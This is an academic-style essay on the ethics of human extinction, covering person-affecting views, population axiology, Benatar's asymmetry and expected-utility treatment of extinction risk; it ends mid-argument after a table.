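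Samuel Scheffler has made the most ambitious claim of this kind. He calls the survival of other people after one's own death the "collective afterlife". His *afterlife conjecture* is that if we stopped believing in the collective afterlife, many things that now matter to us would matter less. We would see less reason to pursue them and be less convinced that they were worthwhile. Cholbi (2015) examines this conjecture in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*.

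If the harm were only this loss of conviction, it would occur before extinction and only if people knew what was coming, like the harm to the living that Schell described. But Handfield notes that what matters may be *having* a future, not merely believing in one. In that case, the woman who revived the language suffers a loss if everyone dies the day after her own peaceful death, though she never finds out. A hedonist will deny that this makes her life worse. But people who think a life can go better or worse because of what happens after it ends can point to something bad about an extinction that nobody foresaw, without appealing to impersonal value.

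Scheffler also thought our reaction to the prospect of extinction suggests that we care about more than experiences, and that we don't decide whether extinction would be bad by adding up its consequences. He thought that valuing something is closely tied to wanting to preserve it, and that we want a personal connection with the future. Cholbi replies that a person with none of these attitudes would have equally strong reasons to hope that humanity survives.

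For instance, someone who thinks that only experiences matter can be distressed by what the last generation will go through. Cholbi argues that we all weigh consequences once we ask what to *do* about extinction, since few people would want to keep our values going through generations of misery. He doubts that valuing a thing always involves wanting to preserve it. Childhood is valuable, but it would be a mistake to want to remain a child for ever. He also considers people who don't experience their lives as stories, whom the philosopher Galen Strawson calls Episodics. They don't need later generations to complete their stories, but they can still hope that humanity lasts because a longer history would contain more good.

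This shows that the hope for survival doesn't depend on Scheffler's account of valuing, but not that the losses he describes are unreal. The sufferings of the last generation can't explain why we would regret a painless, unexpected end. Cholbi's better explanation is that continued human life would make the world better overall, which he describes as an impersonal reason. Someone who thinks that all badness is badness for somebody can't use such reasons, and so has to rely on losses like those that Scheffler and Lenman describe.

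### Whether it matters when humanity ends

Those losses will happen whatever we do, because the stars will burn out and there will eventually be too little energy to sustain life. Handfield therefore compares extinction with later extinction rather than with living for ever.

He models the well-being of generation *i*, in a history of *n* generations, as

w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n)

Here p_i stands for the private goods that generation i produces and enjoys itself, and s_i(n) for the shared goods it gets when later generations carry on its projects. For example, suppose every generation has private goods worth 10 and gets shared goods worth 1 from each of the next three generations, if they exist.

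| Generation | History ends after generation 5 | History ends after generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 |
| 4 | 11 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 |
| 6 | – | 10 |

Adding a sixth generation benefits generations 3, 4 and 5 and makes nobody worse off. Generation 6 is unlucky to come last, but it wouldn't otherwise have existed. So as long as later people help with earlier people's projects, the person-affecting reasons always favour going on a little longer.

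In the shorter history, the generations near the end lose 1, 2 and 3 by having too few successors, for a total of 6. The losses are the same in the longer history, and would be the same if humanity lasted for six hundred generations. This is Lenman's point that somebody has to be last and that, from an impersonal standpoint, "it makes no very obvious difference" when that happens.

Handfield concludes that extinction is not chiefly an impersonal evil. In his view, the strongest reasons to postpone it are *partial*, meaning they depend on people's ties to their own projects and successors, and they belong mainly to those who live near the end. He leaves room for other reasons, allowing that an impartial observer would want the last generations' projects to succeed and assuming for the sake of argument that adding sufficiently good lives makes the world better.

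Handfield also thinks the two kinds of reason will eventually conflict. Suppose the sun is failing and generation 6 would have private goods of −20. Generations 3, 4 and 5 would still gain 1 each from its existence, so they have a reason to create it, but its members would have wretched lives. He holds that lives this bad make the outcome worse, whether or not we say that creating people harms them. If the species lasts long enough, our descendants may have to choose between abandoning their own projects and having children whose lives will be miserable.

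An obvious reply to Lenman is that each of us will also die at some time, and it matters a great deal when. Lenman answers that a human life has a childhood and an old age, while the species has no such stages unless history is heading towards some goal. If we vanished tomorrow, today would have been our old age. Handfield supports him by comparing a species that lives in a city the size of New York for a short time with one that lives in a town the size of Swindon for much longer. If the lives in the two histories match one for one in quality, he sees no reason to prefer the longer history.

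That seems right about length for its own sake. But dying at thirty is bad partly because the person misses good years, not only because it spoils the shape of a life, and humanity could likewise miss good centuries. Most of the people who would have enjoyed those centuries, however, will never exist. Lenman may well be right that the evil of being last is the same whenever it occurs. Whether an early end is impersonally worse for some other reason depends on whether the absence of those people counts, and defenders of the person-affecting restriction deny that it does.

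### Humanity itself, and what it has started

Some philosophers, such as Johann Frick, aren't moved by the happiness of people who might have existed but still want humanity to continue. Fanciullo (2024) explains in *Why prevent human extinction?* that Frick holds that humanity has final value, as natural wonders, great works of art and cultures do, and that responding properly to this value includes being disposed to ensure that humanity survives. But Frick wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state" and not to go "grimly" on, and he accepts that very bad future lives could defeat the reason to preserve it.

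Final value need not be impersonal. Theunissen holds that a well-lived life has final value, but that this value is value for the person who lives it. A defender of Frick who adopted this view would have trouble explaining what is bad about a generation happily choosing to have no children. Humanity would be valuable because human lives are good for the people who live them, and nobody would lose such a life by never being born. To explain why humanity's value calls for *more* human beings, Frick seems to need the claim that humanity's disappearance would be bad even if it were bad for no one.

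Jonathan Bennett gave a different reason in 1978. He denied that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them, yet he felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because humanity has begun long projects it hasn't finished. He regarded this as a personal preference that others need not share. Knutzen tries to turn it into a reason others could accept.

Knutzen distinguishes two kinds of value that a shared activity can have. An activity has *perpetuation-value* if it is good for it to continue, and *progress-value* if it is good to complete it or get closer to completing it. Science can have progress-value because it has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature. Knutzen doubts that art has such a goal, and repeats a story that Picasso came out of the Lascaux cave saying, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years." On his account, extinction would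 be bad partly because it would stop science and similar projects before people had taken them as far as they could. The goal must also be worth reaching, since having started something worthless is no reason to finish it.

This value is supposed to be distinct from welfare. Knutzen compares a long future in which culture stagnates with a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. People are equally happy on average in both, so the longer future contains more total happiness, but he thinks the shorter one is more meaningful and that this could be a reason to choose it. He considers the objection that such achievements are like a human chain of lights that would look beautiful from space if anyone were there to see it, but is pointless if it does nothing for the people in it. He replies that people who take part in science, unlike those in the chain, are pursuing something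 of real value, and that this can give their lives meaning. He thinks that calling science pointless unless it makes people better off assumes that only welfare matters.

Knutzen calls his view impersonal because the value of completing a project doesn't depend on any particular person completing it or finding it meaningful. But someone who rejects impersonal value can still accept part of the view. Knutzen compares science to a relay race lasting several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory although they die before the finish. If humanity went extinct before finishing, those runners would lose their share. Knutzen thinks it would be narcissistic to care mainly about one's own contribution. Concern for the early runners could extend to people who took no part in the race but made sacrifices for later generations. Fanciullo reports that Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard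 argue that we would wrong such people by failing to ensure that humanity continues.

The appeal to unfinished business also gives a modest answer to Lenman. The timing of extinction can matter without any grand purpose in history, as long as people have started things that can be finished. Oddly, though, the appeal implies that if physicists completed the theory of nature on Tuesday, extinction on Wednesday would be less bad than extinction on Monday. Knutzen accepts that his explanation no longer applies once the business is finished, and offers it as one of several reasons why extinction would be bad.

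Fanciullo argues against everyone, including Frick and Scheffler, who thinks humanity's survival has some value beyond the welfare of future people. He asks us to compare extinction with two futures, one in which every life is just barely not worth living and one in which every life is just barely worth living. Extinction seems better than the first future and worse than the second. We can get from the first to the second by improving one life at a time. If only welfare counts, survival becomes better than extinction when the good in people's lives outweighs the bad. If humanity's survival has value of its own, it is harder to say when survival becomes better.

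Suppose that there will be 1,000 future lives, each worth either 1 or −1, that extinction counts as 0, and that humanity's survival adds 10. If 497 lives are good and 503 are bad, the lives add up to −6 but the total is 4, so this future is better than extinction even though its lives are bad on balance. We could avoid this result by counting the extra 10 only when the lives are good on balance. Then 501 good lives and 499 bad ones give a total of 12, but changing one good life to a bad one lowers the total to 0. Fanciullo thinks the additional value either implausibly makes up for bad lives or depends on an arbitrary restriction.

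A defender of Frick could accept that the additional value sometimes makes up for bad lives. Whenever two things have value, some amount of one can compensate for a shortage of the other, and nobody concludes that only one of them matters. But in this case particular people would have to live the bad lives, and humanity's continuation would be little comfort to them. A defender could instead let the additional value grow gradually as people's lives improve, starting from zero when the good and bad balance out. That avoids the sudden drop, but a value that rises and falls with welfare in this way begins to look like welfare counted twice.

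### Who needs impersonal value

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, and uses the distinction to divide views about extinction into three groups. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct involves suffering or cuts lives short. On *further-loss views*, being extinct is also bad, because of what the world then lacks. *Pro-extinctionists* think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of them condemn killing anyone to bring extinction about. Torres, who mostly favours an equivalence view, applied this classification in 2025 to extinction caused by an artificial superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds human abilities.

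In one of Torres's scenarios, the machine kills everyone. In another, it persuades people with good arguments that having children is wrong, and the last person dies about 120 years later.

| View | The machine kills everyone | The machine persuades people to stop having children | Does it need impersonal value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad, if nobody suffers or dies early | No |
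| Further-loss | Very bad, with a further loss afterwards | Still very bad | Yes, if the loss is future happiness or humanity's final value; no, if it is the failure of people's own projects |
| Pro-extinctionist | The killing is very bad, but the world is better afterwards | Better than continuing | Usually, unless the benefit is to other animals |

As the last column shows, whether a view counts being extinct as bad doesn't settle whether it needs impersonal value. When the language dies out after its reviver's death, the loss comes after extinction, but it is a loss for *her*. Someone can therefore hold a further-loss view and still believe that all badness is badness for somebody. Richard Kraut, who rejects goodness that isn't good for anyone, calls human extinction the greatest of all catastrophes, according to Da Silva. But if Kraut's reason includes the good lives that future people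 would have had, he needs to explain how those people lose anything by never existing.

The superintelligence might also carry on some of our projects. Handfield thinks that our projects need successors with some cultural connection to us, who need not belong to our species. If aliens who had never heard of us made the discoveries we had hoped for, that would not benefit us. A machine that had learned its physics from humans is a less clear case. If it completed the theory of nature, perhaps the dead physicists' project would have succeeded, even though humanity, whose final value Frick wants to preserve, no longer existed. Torres sets such cases aside by focusing on a machine whose existence has no moral value.

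Pro-extinctionists have to say whom extinction would be better for. Those who want human beings to disappear for the sake of wildlife can point to the animals that would benefit. Those who want to prevent human misery can't point to the people who would have been miserable, because a person who is never born isn't better off for having missed a miserable life. If they say that the world would still be better without the misery, they are relying on impersonal value, just as people do when they regret the happy lives that extinction would prevent. David Benatar defends the judgement about misery but rejects the one about happy lives, which requires him to treat the absence of pain differently from the absence of pleasure.

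## Whether an empty outcome has value zero, some other value or none

When Benatar calls the absence of pain good, he might mean that a world without people has something good about it, or only that it is better than a world in which people suffer. "Extinction is bad" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the empty outcome is bad in itself (*absolute* badness), or only that it is worse than what would otherwise have happened (*comparative* badness).

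### Two happy futures and an empty one

Suppose the same 100 people could live in either of two futures. In future F each of them has a life worth 5, and in future G each has a life worth 1, where any life above 0 is worth living. In a third outcome nobody lives at all. Three well-known theories score these outcomes as follows:

| Theory | F | G | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism (add up everyone's welfare) | 500 | 100 | 0 |
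| Critical-level utilitarianism (subtract 2 from each person's welfare, then add) | 300 | −100 | 0 |
| Average utilitarianism (add up welfare and divide by the number of people) | 5 | 1 | 0/0, undefined |

None of the three gives the empty outcome a negative score, so someone who relies on them alone can't call it bad in the absolute sense. A total utilitarian can still say that it is worse than F by 500 and worse than G by 100. On the critical-level theory, the empty outcome is worse than F but better than G, even though everybody in G is glad to be alive.

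An empty outcome can also be better than the alternative without having anything good in it. Crisp thinks it is not unreasonable to believe that no amount of good could make up for an hour of torture by electric shock. If that belief is true, and one person in F has to go through such an hour, the empty outcome is better than F however happy the other 99 are. Crisp claims only that extinction might be good and that we should think about it much more than we have.

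The empty outcome is bad in itself only if we count something besides welfare, as Tom did when he took off 90 points for the loss of music and science. Even then, a critical-level utilitarian who shared Tom's view would prefer the empty outcome to G, because they would score the empty outcome at −90 and G at −100.

Absolute badness also needs explaining. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, note that many philosophers treat "better" as more basic than "good" and derive levels of goodness only from comparisons. A good outcome would then mean one that is better than some baseline. If that baseline is a world with nobody in it, the empty outcome is by definition not bad, but we can't infer from this whether to regret extinction.

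### Which life counts as zero

We can put the zero of a utility function, which represents an agent's preferences between gambles, wherever we like, but we can't do this with the welfare of a life. Suppose we subtracted 3 from every life's welfare, so that F's people were at 2 and G's at −2. F would then total 200 and G −200, but the empty outcome would stay at 0 because it has no lives to regrade, and it would now rank above G. So a total utilitarian has to decide which lives count as 0 before she adds anything up.

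*The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, calls a life *neutral* if it is neither better nor worse, from the viewpoint of the person living it, than a life without any experiences. By convention, a neutral life has a welfare level of 0. The *critical level* is the welfare level at which adding a person leaves the outcome exactly as good as before. Total utilitarians also set the critical level at 0, but it can be higher.

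Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, recommend a critical level above neutrality to avoid the *repugnant conclusion*. This is Parfit's name for the claim that for any population with excellent lives, there is a better one in which a great many people have lives barely worth living. If we add up welfare, 501 people with lives like those in G are better than F, by 501 to 500. With a critical level of 2, each of those lives lowers the score by 1, so no number of them could be better than F.

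Another motive for a critical level is that it can give weight to longevity. Mogensen (2023) attributes this view to the economist and philosopher John Broome in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. With a critical level of 2, one life worth 10 counts for 8, whereas two lives half as long, worth 5 each, together count for 6.

But a critical level also has unpleasant consequences. Ten people with lives worth −5 each have a combined score of −70, which is higher than G's −100. So a critical-level utilitarian has to accept that creating ten people whose lives are worse than nothing is better than creating a hundred people who would be glad to be alive. That seems at least as hard to accept as the repugnant conclusion.

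Blackorby and colleagues treat an empty population as something a planner might reasonably choose. Their planner has a fixed stock of some resource, decides how many people there will be and shares the stock equally among them. If the stock is tiny, having nobody may be best. They prove that, if she wastes nothing, her choices fit a single consistent ranking exactly when being willing to choose nobody with one stock commits her to choosing nobody with any smaller stock.

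The argument ranks the empty population like any other. Suppose having nobody is at least as good as anything she could do with 100 sacks of grain. Any population she could feed on 90 sacks would do better on 100, and even then it would be no better than having nobody. So with 90 sacks, having nobody is best.

### The average welfare of nobody

Average utilitarianism leaves the value of an empty outcome undefined, because calculating the average would mean dividing zero by zero. Blackorby and colleagues mention that the theory can be amended to let an empty population be best when resources are very low. The simplest amendment gives the empty outcome a score of 0, so any population whose average life is worth living ranks above it. But nothing in the idea of an average makes 0 a better choice than 2 or −50, so choosing 0 requires a separate judgement about emptiness.

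*Variable value* theories offer a better reason for giving an empty outcome the value 0. They multiply average welfare by an amount that grows with the population but eventually levels off. The result is close to total utilitarianism for small populations and to average utilitarianism for large ones. Since the smallest populations get roughly the scores that total utilitarianism would give them, it is natural to give the empty population 0, as total utilitarianism does.

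The gap doesn't arise for actual extinction, because people have already lived. Mogensen compares only worlds that share our past. Suppose 100 people lived before the choice, each with a life worth 3. The average over all of history is then 4 if F follows, 2 if G follows and 3 if nobody does. An average utilitarian therefore ranks extinction between F and G, just as if she had a critical level of 3. Mogensen cites a proof by Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas that average and variable value theories always behave in roughly this way when the population our choices can't affect is large enough.

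On these theories, whether extinction is worse than survival depends on how good past lives were. If past lives were worth −3 on average, a future of 100 people at −1 would raise the average to −2, so survival would be better than extinction even though the future lives would not be worth living. Mogensen thinks a negative past average is far from absurd, because most of the creatures that have ever lived were wild animals, and there is some reason to fear that their lives were bad on average.

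Most philosophers find this result extremely implausible, but other people may not. Mogensen and his colleagues found that non-philosophers comparing concrete populations tended to approve of adding unhappy people if this raised the average. When asked about this in the abstract, they tended to disapprove, but only mildly, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good).

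### What the theories imply about our survival

F and G contain only people, whereas our survival also affects animals. Several of Mogensen's verdicts depend on this:

| Theory | What it implies about human survival, according to Mogensen |
|---|---|
| Negative utilitarianism (only suffering counts) | Favours the end of every being that can suffer, but not obviously of human beings alone |
| Total utilitarianism | Favours survival if future lives are good, unless we displace too many animals with lives worth living |
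| Critical-level utilitarianism | Most animals' lives probably fall below the level, so our wiping them out may improve the world |
| Average and variable value theories | Depends on the welfare of everyone our choices can't affect |
| Prioritarianism (benefits matter more the worse off a person is) | Less favourable to survival than total utilitarianism |
| Egalitarianism (inequality is bad in itself) | Counts against survival, since more people probably means more inequality |
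| Perfectionism (excellence is good in itself) | May favour a shorter history, if later achievements would be lesser ones |
| Conservatism (we should keep existing things of value) | Supports survival less than its defenders claim |

Mogensen illustrates the perfectionist verdict with Francis Ford Coppola's career, which he suggests would have been greater if Coppola had retired in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. If we judge humanity's achievements by their average, as we seem to judge a director's, a long and comfortable decline could be worse than an early end, even if it included further achievements. Frick's reason for wanting humanity to continue is conservatism, but Mogensen points out that human beings are destroying other species and ecosystems that a conservative may also want to keep.

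Mogensen also considers a version of total utilitarianism in which no amount of certain lower goods can match some higher ones. This reverses Crisp's thought about torture. The best human lives might then outweigh any number of only slightly bad lives, which could include those of factory-farmed chickens if their lives aren't as bad as many people believe.

### If happy lives make no difference

In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, Broome (1996) asks whether theories of population can accommodate the intuition that adding happy people is neutral. If that intuition is right, F and G both seem to tie with emptiness. But they can't both be exactly as good as emptiness, because that would make them exactly as good as each other, when all 100 people are better off in F. Broome later made an argument of this form himself.

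We could say instead that emptiness is *incomparable* with both F and G, meaning that it is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as either. This avoids the contradiction, because two things can each be incomparable with a third even when one of them is better than the other. For example, a holiday in Rome and the same holiday at £10 less may both be incomparable with a new piano, even though the cheaper holiday is better than the more expensive one.

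Incomparability has a strange consequence, however. In future H, fifty of the 100 people have lives worth −1 and the other fifty have lives worth 5. H seems better than G, because fifty people lose 2 while the other fifty gain 4. If emptiness were better than H, it would also be better than G, which incomparability rules out. So emptiness isn't better than H, even though H contains fifty lives not worth living and the other fifty should count for nothing. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it swallows up bad things.

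The argument, which Mogensen gives with smaller numbers, matters for people who accept the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy one doesn't make it better. Critics have said that such people must welcome extinction, since any future will include some miserable lives. That follows only if a bad thing and a neutral thing always add up to a bad thing, an assumption that Frick calls the *decomposition principle* and that is false in H.

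Frick's view faces a problem because adding happy people can also cancel out other goods. Suppose a woman living alone has a life worth 5, and that it would be worth 6 if a second person came into existence with a life worth 1. It would be better for both to have lives worth 5 than for one to have 6 and the other 1, since they would be equal and have more welfare in total. But by the intuition that adding a happy person is neutral, both having 5 is no better than the woman living alone at 5. The outcome with 6 and 1 is therefore no better than her living alone either, even though she gains and the newcomer's existence is neutral. Similarly, the arrival of happy people could cancel out whatever final value humanity's survival has. Someone who shares Frick's view of possible people may then be unable to say that extinction would be worse than survival, even if every future life would be good.

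Broome concluded that we should give up the intuition. Many of his critics would rather give up the decomposition principle.

### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar claims that an absent pain is good even if the person who would have felt it never exists, whereas an absent pleasure isn't bad if there is nobody to miss it. Suppose each life in F contains pleasure worth 6 and pain worth 1. Then the pain is a disadvantage of F compared with emptiness, but the pleasure is not an advantage. According to Mogensen, Benatar infers that coming into existence is always a net harm if a life contains any suffering, and that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people". A life of pure pleasure would be neither better nor worse than never existing.

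Mogensen's main objection is that this inference uses the decomposition principle again, since it adds a bad thing to a neutral thing and gets a bad thing. He also argues that Benatar has reason to reject the principle. Benatar is indifferent between never existing and a life with two periods, each containing mild pleasure worth 1. A life with pleasure worth 5 in the first period and pain worth 1 in the second seems better than that mild life, so it can't be worse than never existing. To avoid this result, Benatar would apparently have to deny that it is ever better to go through some pain for greater happiness at another time, which is hard to believe given examples such as going to the dentist.

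Whether Benatar needs impersonal value depends on whether "good" and "bad" are absolute or comparative in his asymmetry. If "absent pain is good" means only that it is better than pain, most people will agree. But then "absent pleasure is not bad" should mean that it is no worse than pleasure, which someone who regrets the loss of F denies. The second claim is much more attractive in its absolute sense, since an uninhabited planet doesn't seem terrible, but the planet could still be worse than F. The asymmetry probably appeals to us partly because we read the first claim as comparative and the second as absolute.

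If both claims are absolute, the absence of pain in an empty outcome is good without being good for anybody in that outcome, which looks like impersonal value. But if an absence can be impersonally good, we need to know why the absence of F's happiness can't be impersonally bad. A defender of Benatar might answer that the absence of pain is good for the person who would have suffered, judged by her interests. This answer depends on whether never existing can be better or worse for someone.

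### Whether it can be better to exist

Broome thinks it can't be better for a person to live than never to have lived. If it were, he argues, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for".

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz agree that this conclusion would be absurd, but they deny that it follows. "Better for" relates three things, all of which must exist: the woman, the state of her having a certain life, and the state of her never existing. They regard states as abstract, so both states exist whichever one is actual. The woman is not abstract, but she does exist, so her life can be better for her than never existing. If she had never existed, one of the three would have been missing, and nothing would have been better or worse for her.

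Bykvist defends a principle that would rule out this reply. Roughly, if one outcome is better for a person than another, it must remain better for her whichever of them comes about. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think we find the principle convincing because we usually compare outcomes in which the person exists either way.

Bykvist's principle would be hard to resist if "better for her" meant "gives her more welfare", because someone who never exists has no level of welfare to compare. Melinda Roberts gives such a person a level of zero, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call that nonsensical. They propose instead that we imagine a guardian angel who cares only about the woman. The angel would prefer that she exist if her life would be worth living, and that she not exist if it would be nothing but torment. In terms of fitting attitudes, one outcome is better for her than another if we ought to prefer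 it for her sake. They admit that this is circular if "for her sake" just means "caring only about what is better for her".

The angel doesn't help Benatar. The pleasure in the lives in F far exceeds the pain, so each angel would want her charge to live. If nobody exists, the reasoning that answers Broome also implies that there is nobody for whom the absence of pain is better. So if the absence of pain in an empty world is good, it must be impersonally good.

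Not everyone accepts this way of comparing existence with non-existence. *Person-affecting utilitarianism* argues that any such comparison of what is good for a person carries problematic metaphysical commitments. Its preferred theory compares only populations of the same size, so it can't rank F against emptiness. Tucker would presumably object too, since he denies that abstract states bear value.

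If Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, F is better than emptiness for the people in F if F comes about. If emptiness comes about, F isn't better for anyone, because nobody exists. But whether F is a better outcome shouldn't depend on which of the two comes about, so Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prefer a wider person-affecting restriction, which counts everyone who would exist in either outcome. By this standard, emptiness can be worse than F even though nobody exists in it to lose anything.

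Arrhenius and Rabinowicz acknowledge a drawback. Suppose that an outcome is better if it is better for everyone who would exist in either outcome. Starting from F, raise the 100 people from 5 to 6 and add 1,000 people with lives worth 0.5. This is better for the original people, and also for the newcomers if a life worth living is better than never existing. Now share the welfare equally, so that all 1,100 have lives worth 1. The total is the same and the inequality has gone, so this seems at least as good. So 1,100 lives like those in G are better than F, and repeating these steps leads to the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz say we could take this as an argument for accepting that conclusion, or as a reason to be careful with the initial supposition.

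### Better than something with no value

People who say that the empty outcome has "no value at all" could mean three things. They could mean that it is neutral, with a value of zero, just as an empty bank account has a balance of £0. They could mean that it is incomparable with every populated outcome, though this is hard to accept because almost everyone thinks it would be better for nobody to exist than for 100 people to live in agony from birth to death. Or they could mean that it has no value of its own but can still be compared with other outcomes. Similarly, someone without a bank account has no balance, not even zero, but she would be better off with an account containing £500.

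Garcia (2023), in *Value Relations sans Evaluative Grounds*, defends the general idea behind this last answer. He argues that ordinary descriptive facts can directly explain why one thing is better than another, without reference to the value of either. F could then be better than emptiness because 100 people enjoy their lives in F and nobody does in the empty outcome. This fits well with the fitting-attitude analysis, since we can have a reason to prefer F without having a reason to feel anything in particular about emptiness.

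In *Detaching Betterness From Value*, Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023) considers the more radical possibility that one thing could be better than another when neither has any value. He imagines someone who thinks that any change from a state of affairs that is neither good nor bad would be better, as long as it didn't lead to something bad. The new situation wouldn't have to be good. Opponents will say that "better" has to mean "more good or less bad". They can compare it with "less blue", which would be a misleading description of a wall with no blue in it. Rønnow-Rasmussen doesn't claim to settle the matter, but he thinks such replies are weaker than they seem.

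We can compare F with extinction without the radical claim. Lives worth 5 are good, and even Rønnow-Rasmussen's opponents can allow that something good is better than something with no value. The radical claim would be useful to someone who agrees with Sidgwick that neither of two sterile planets is good, but still thinks the one with coloured ice is better than the one covered in gravel.

Rønnow-Rasmussen also describes Rabinowicz's distinction between two kinds of neutrality, which shows how being neutral could differ from having no value. A thing is *strictly* neutral if we ought to be indifferent to it. It is *weakly* neutral if we may favour it, disfavour it or be indifferent. If emptiness is only weakly neutral, then people can find the thought of a silent Earth peaceful or dreadful without making a mistake, though they all ought to prefer F. But we can't infer from this how much worse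 than F emptiness is, which anyone deciding whether to risk extinction for a chance of F needs to know.

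## What von Neumann-Morgenstern coherence says about an agent's values

Suppose a government can run an experiment that will probably lead to a flourishing future but might painlessly end humanity. To decide whether to take the risk, the government needs to know how much worse extinction is than flourishing, relative to the other possible outcomes. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to express such comparisons as numbers, using an agent's preferences between gambles.

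### Four axioms and a theorem

A *gamble* assigns probabilities to outcomes, such as a 90% chance of flourishing and a 10% chance of extinction. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. The agent doesn't have to be alive in it. If a father cares how his daughter gets on after his death, the outcomes he ranks have to include those years. A person can also rank the outcome "everyone dies next week and the Earth goes on without us". Von Neumann-Morgenstern coherence allows an agent to care about nothing after its own death, but doesn't require it.

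Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four axioms, which apply to any gambles X, Y and Z:

1. Completeness: the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then it prefers a chance *p* of X and otherwise Z to the same chance *p* of Y and otherwise Z.
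4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and it prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

The probabilities in the last two axioms lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Independence means that if you prefer a boat to a piano, you should also prefer a raffle ticket with a 1% chance of the boat to one with a 1% chance of the piano, since the tickets give you the same thing in the other 99% of cases. Likewise, someone who prefers flourishing to extinction must prefer any shift of probability from extinction to flourishing that leaves the rest of the gamble unchanged.

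According to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its *utility*, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. We can call an agent *coherent* if its preferences satisfy the axioms. A coherent agent need not do any arithmetic, because the utilities only represent its preferences.

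If a function *u* represents the agent's preferences, then so does *au* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*, but no other function does. So we can choose which outcome scores 0 and how big a unit is, as we can with temperature, an analogy that von Neumann and Morgenstern drew themselves. Greaves (2017) explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that this choice doesn't affect ratios of differences. For example, warming a room from 10°C to 30°C is twice the change from 10°C to 20°C, whether we measure it in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

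### Putting a number on extinction

Of the three futures that Ruth and Tom scored earlier, Nadia likes flourishing best, painless extinction second and misery least, so we can give misery a utility of 0 and flourishing a utility of 1. To find the utility of extinction, we ask her to choose between certain extinction and a gamble that leads to either flourishing or misery. She prefers extinction if flourishing is very unlikely, and the gamble if flourishing is very likely. If she is indifferent when the gamble gives a 30% chance of flourishing and a 70% chance of misery, extinction must have the same utility as that gamble, which is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

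If we multiply all of Nadia's utilities by 10 and subtract 3, extinction scores 0. Another agent, Paul, is indifferent only when the chance of flourishing is 90%, so extinction scores 0.9 for him. We can move that to 0 as well.

| Agent and scale | Flourishing | Extinction | Misery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Nadia, 10*u* − 3 | 7 | 0 | −3 |
| Paul, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
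| Paul, 10*u* − 9 | 1 | 0 | −9 |

Paul is as coherent as Nadia. Both can assign extinction a utility of 0, even though he would choose extinction over a 50% chance of flourishing and she would take the chance. To compare them, we have to look at the gaps between utilities. For Nadia, the gap between flourishing and extinction is 7/3 of the gap between extinction and misery, whichever of her scales we use. For Paul, it is 1/9.

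Setting extinction at 0 can be convenient because a positive number then means "better than extinction", and nobody has to claim that extinction is neutral in any deeper sense. In 2025, work on the prospects for "eutopia", a future close to the best we could achieve, stipulated that guaranteed extinction has a value of 0. But a reader pointed out that "extinction" covers many outcomes. A violent end would presumably have negative value, and an end after a million pleasant years would have positive value. The writers agreed that they should at least have said "near-term extinction", and that only a very specific outcome could score exactly 0.

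Ruth's and Tom's scores count as utilities only if they match their preferences between gambles. Ruth gave flourishing 80, misery −60 and extinction 0, so she would have to be indifferent between extinction and a gamble with a 3/7 (about 43%) chance of flourishing and misery otherwise. Tom gave extinction −90, which is lower than his score for misery, so no gamble between flourishing and misery is as bad for him as extinction. He would instead have to be indifferent between certain misery and a gamble with a 3/17 (about 18%) chance of flourishing and extinction otherwise. If we rescale his scores so that misery is 0 and flourishing is 1, extinction is about −0.21.

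Some people's preferences can't be represented by a number. Suppose someone prefers flourishing to a merely decent future, and a decent future to extinction, but would choose the decent future over a gamble with a 99.9999% chance of flourishing and a 0.0001% chance of extinction. If she would refuse the gamble however small the risk of extinction became, she violates continuity. A coherent agent can think extinction a billion times worse than a lost holiday, but not infinitely worse. Anyone who would rather humanity died out than run the slightest risk of a single hour of torture also violates continuity. Continuity is probably the least secure of the four axioms, since Gustafsson, who defends them all, says he can find only something that is almost a money-pump argument for it.

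### Judging a gamble by what happens if one survives

Someone who thinks that nothing is good or bad after she dies may want to compare her options only by how well they would go if she survived. To score a gamble, she would add up the utilities of the outcomes in which she survives, weighted by their probabilities, and divide by her chance of surviving.

Suppose option A gives her a 10% chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 90% chance of death, while option B gives her 0.6 for certain. By her rule A scores 1 and beats B. Now mix each option half-and-half with a certain outcome worth 0, which she would survive:

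| Option | Chance of survival | Score given survival |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.1/0.1 = 1 |
| B | 100% | 0.6 |
| Half A, half a sure 0 | 55% | 0.05/0.55 ≈ 0.09 |
| Half B, half a sure 0 | 100% | 0.3 |

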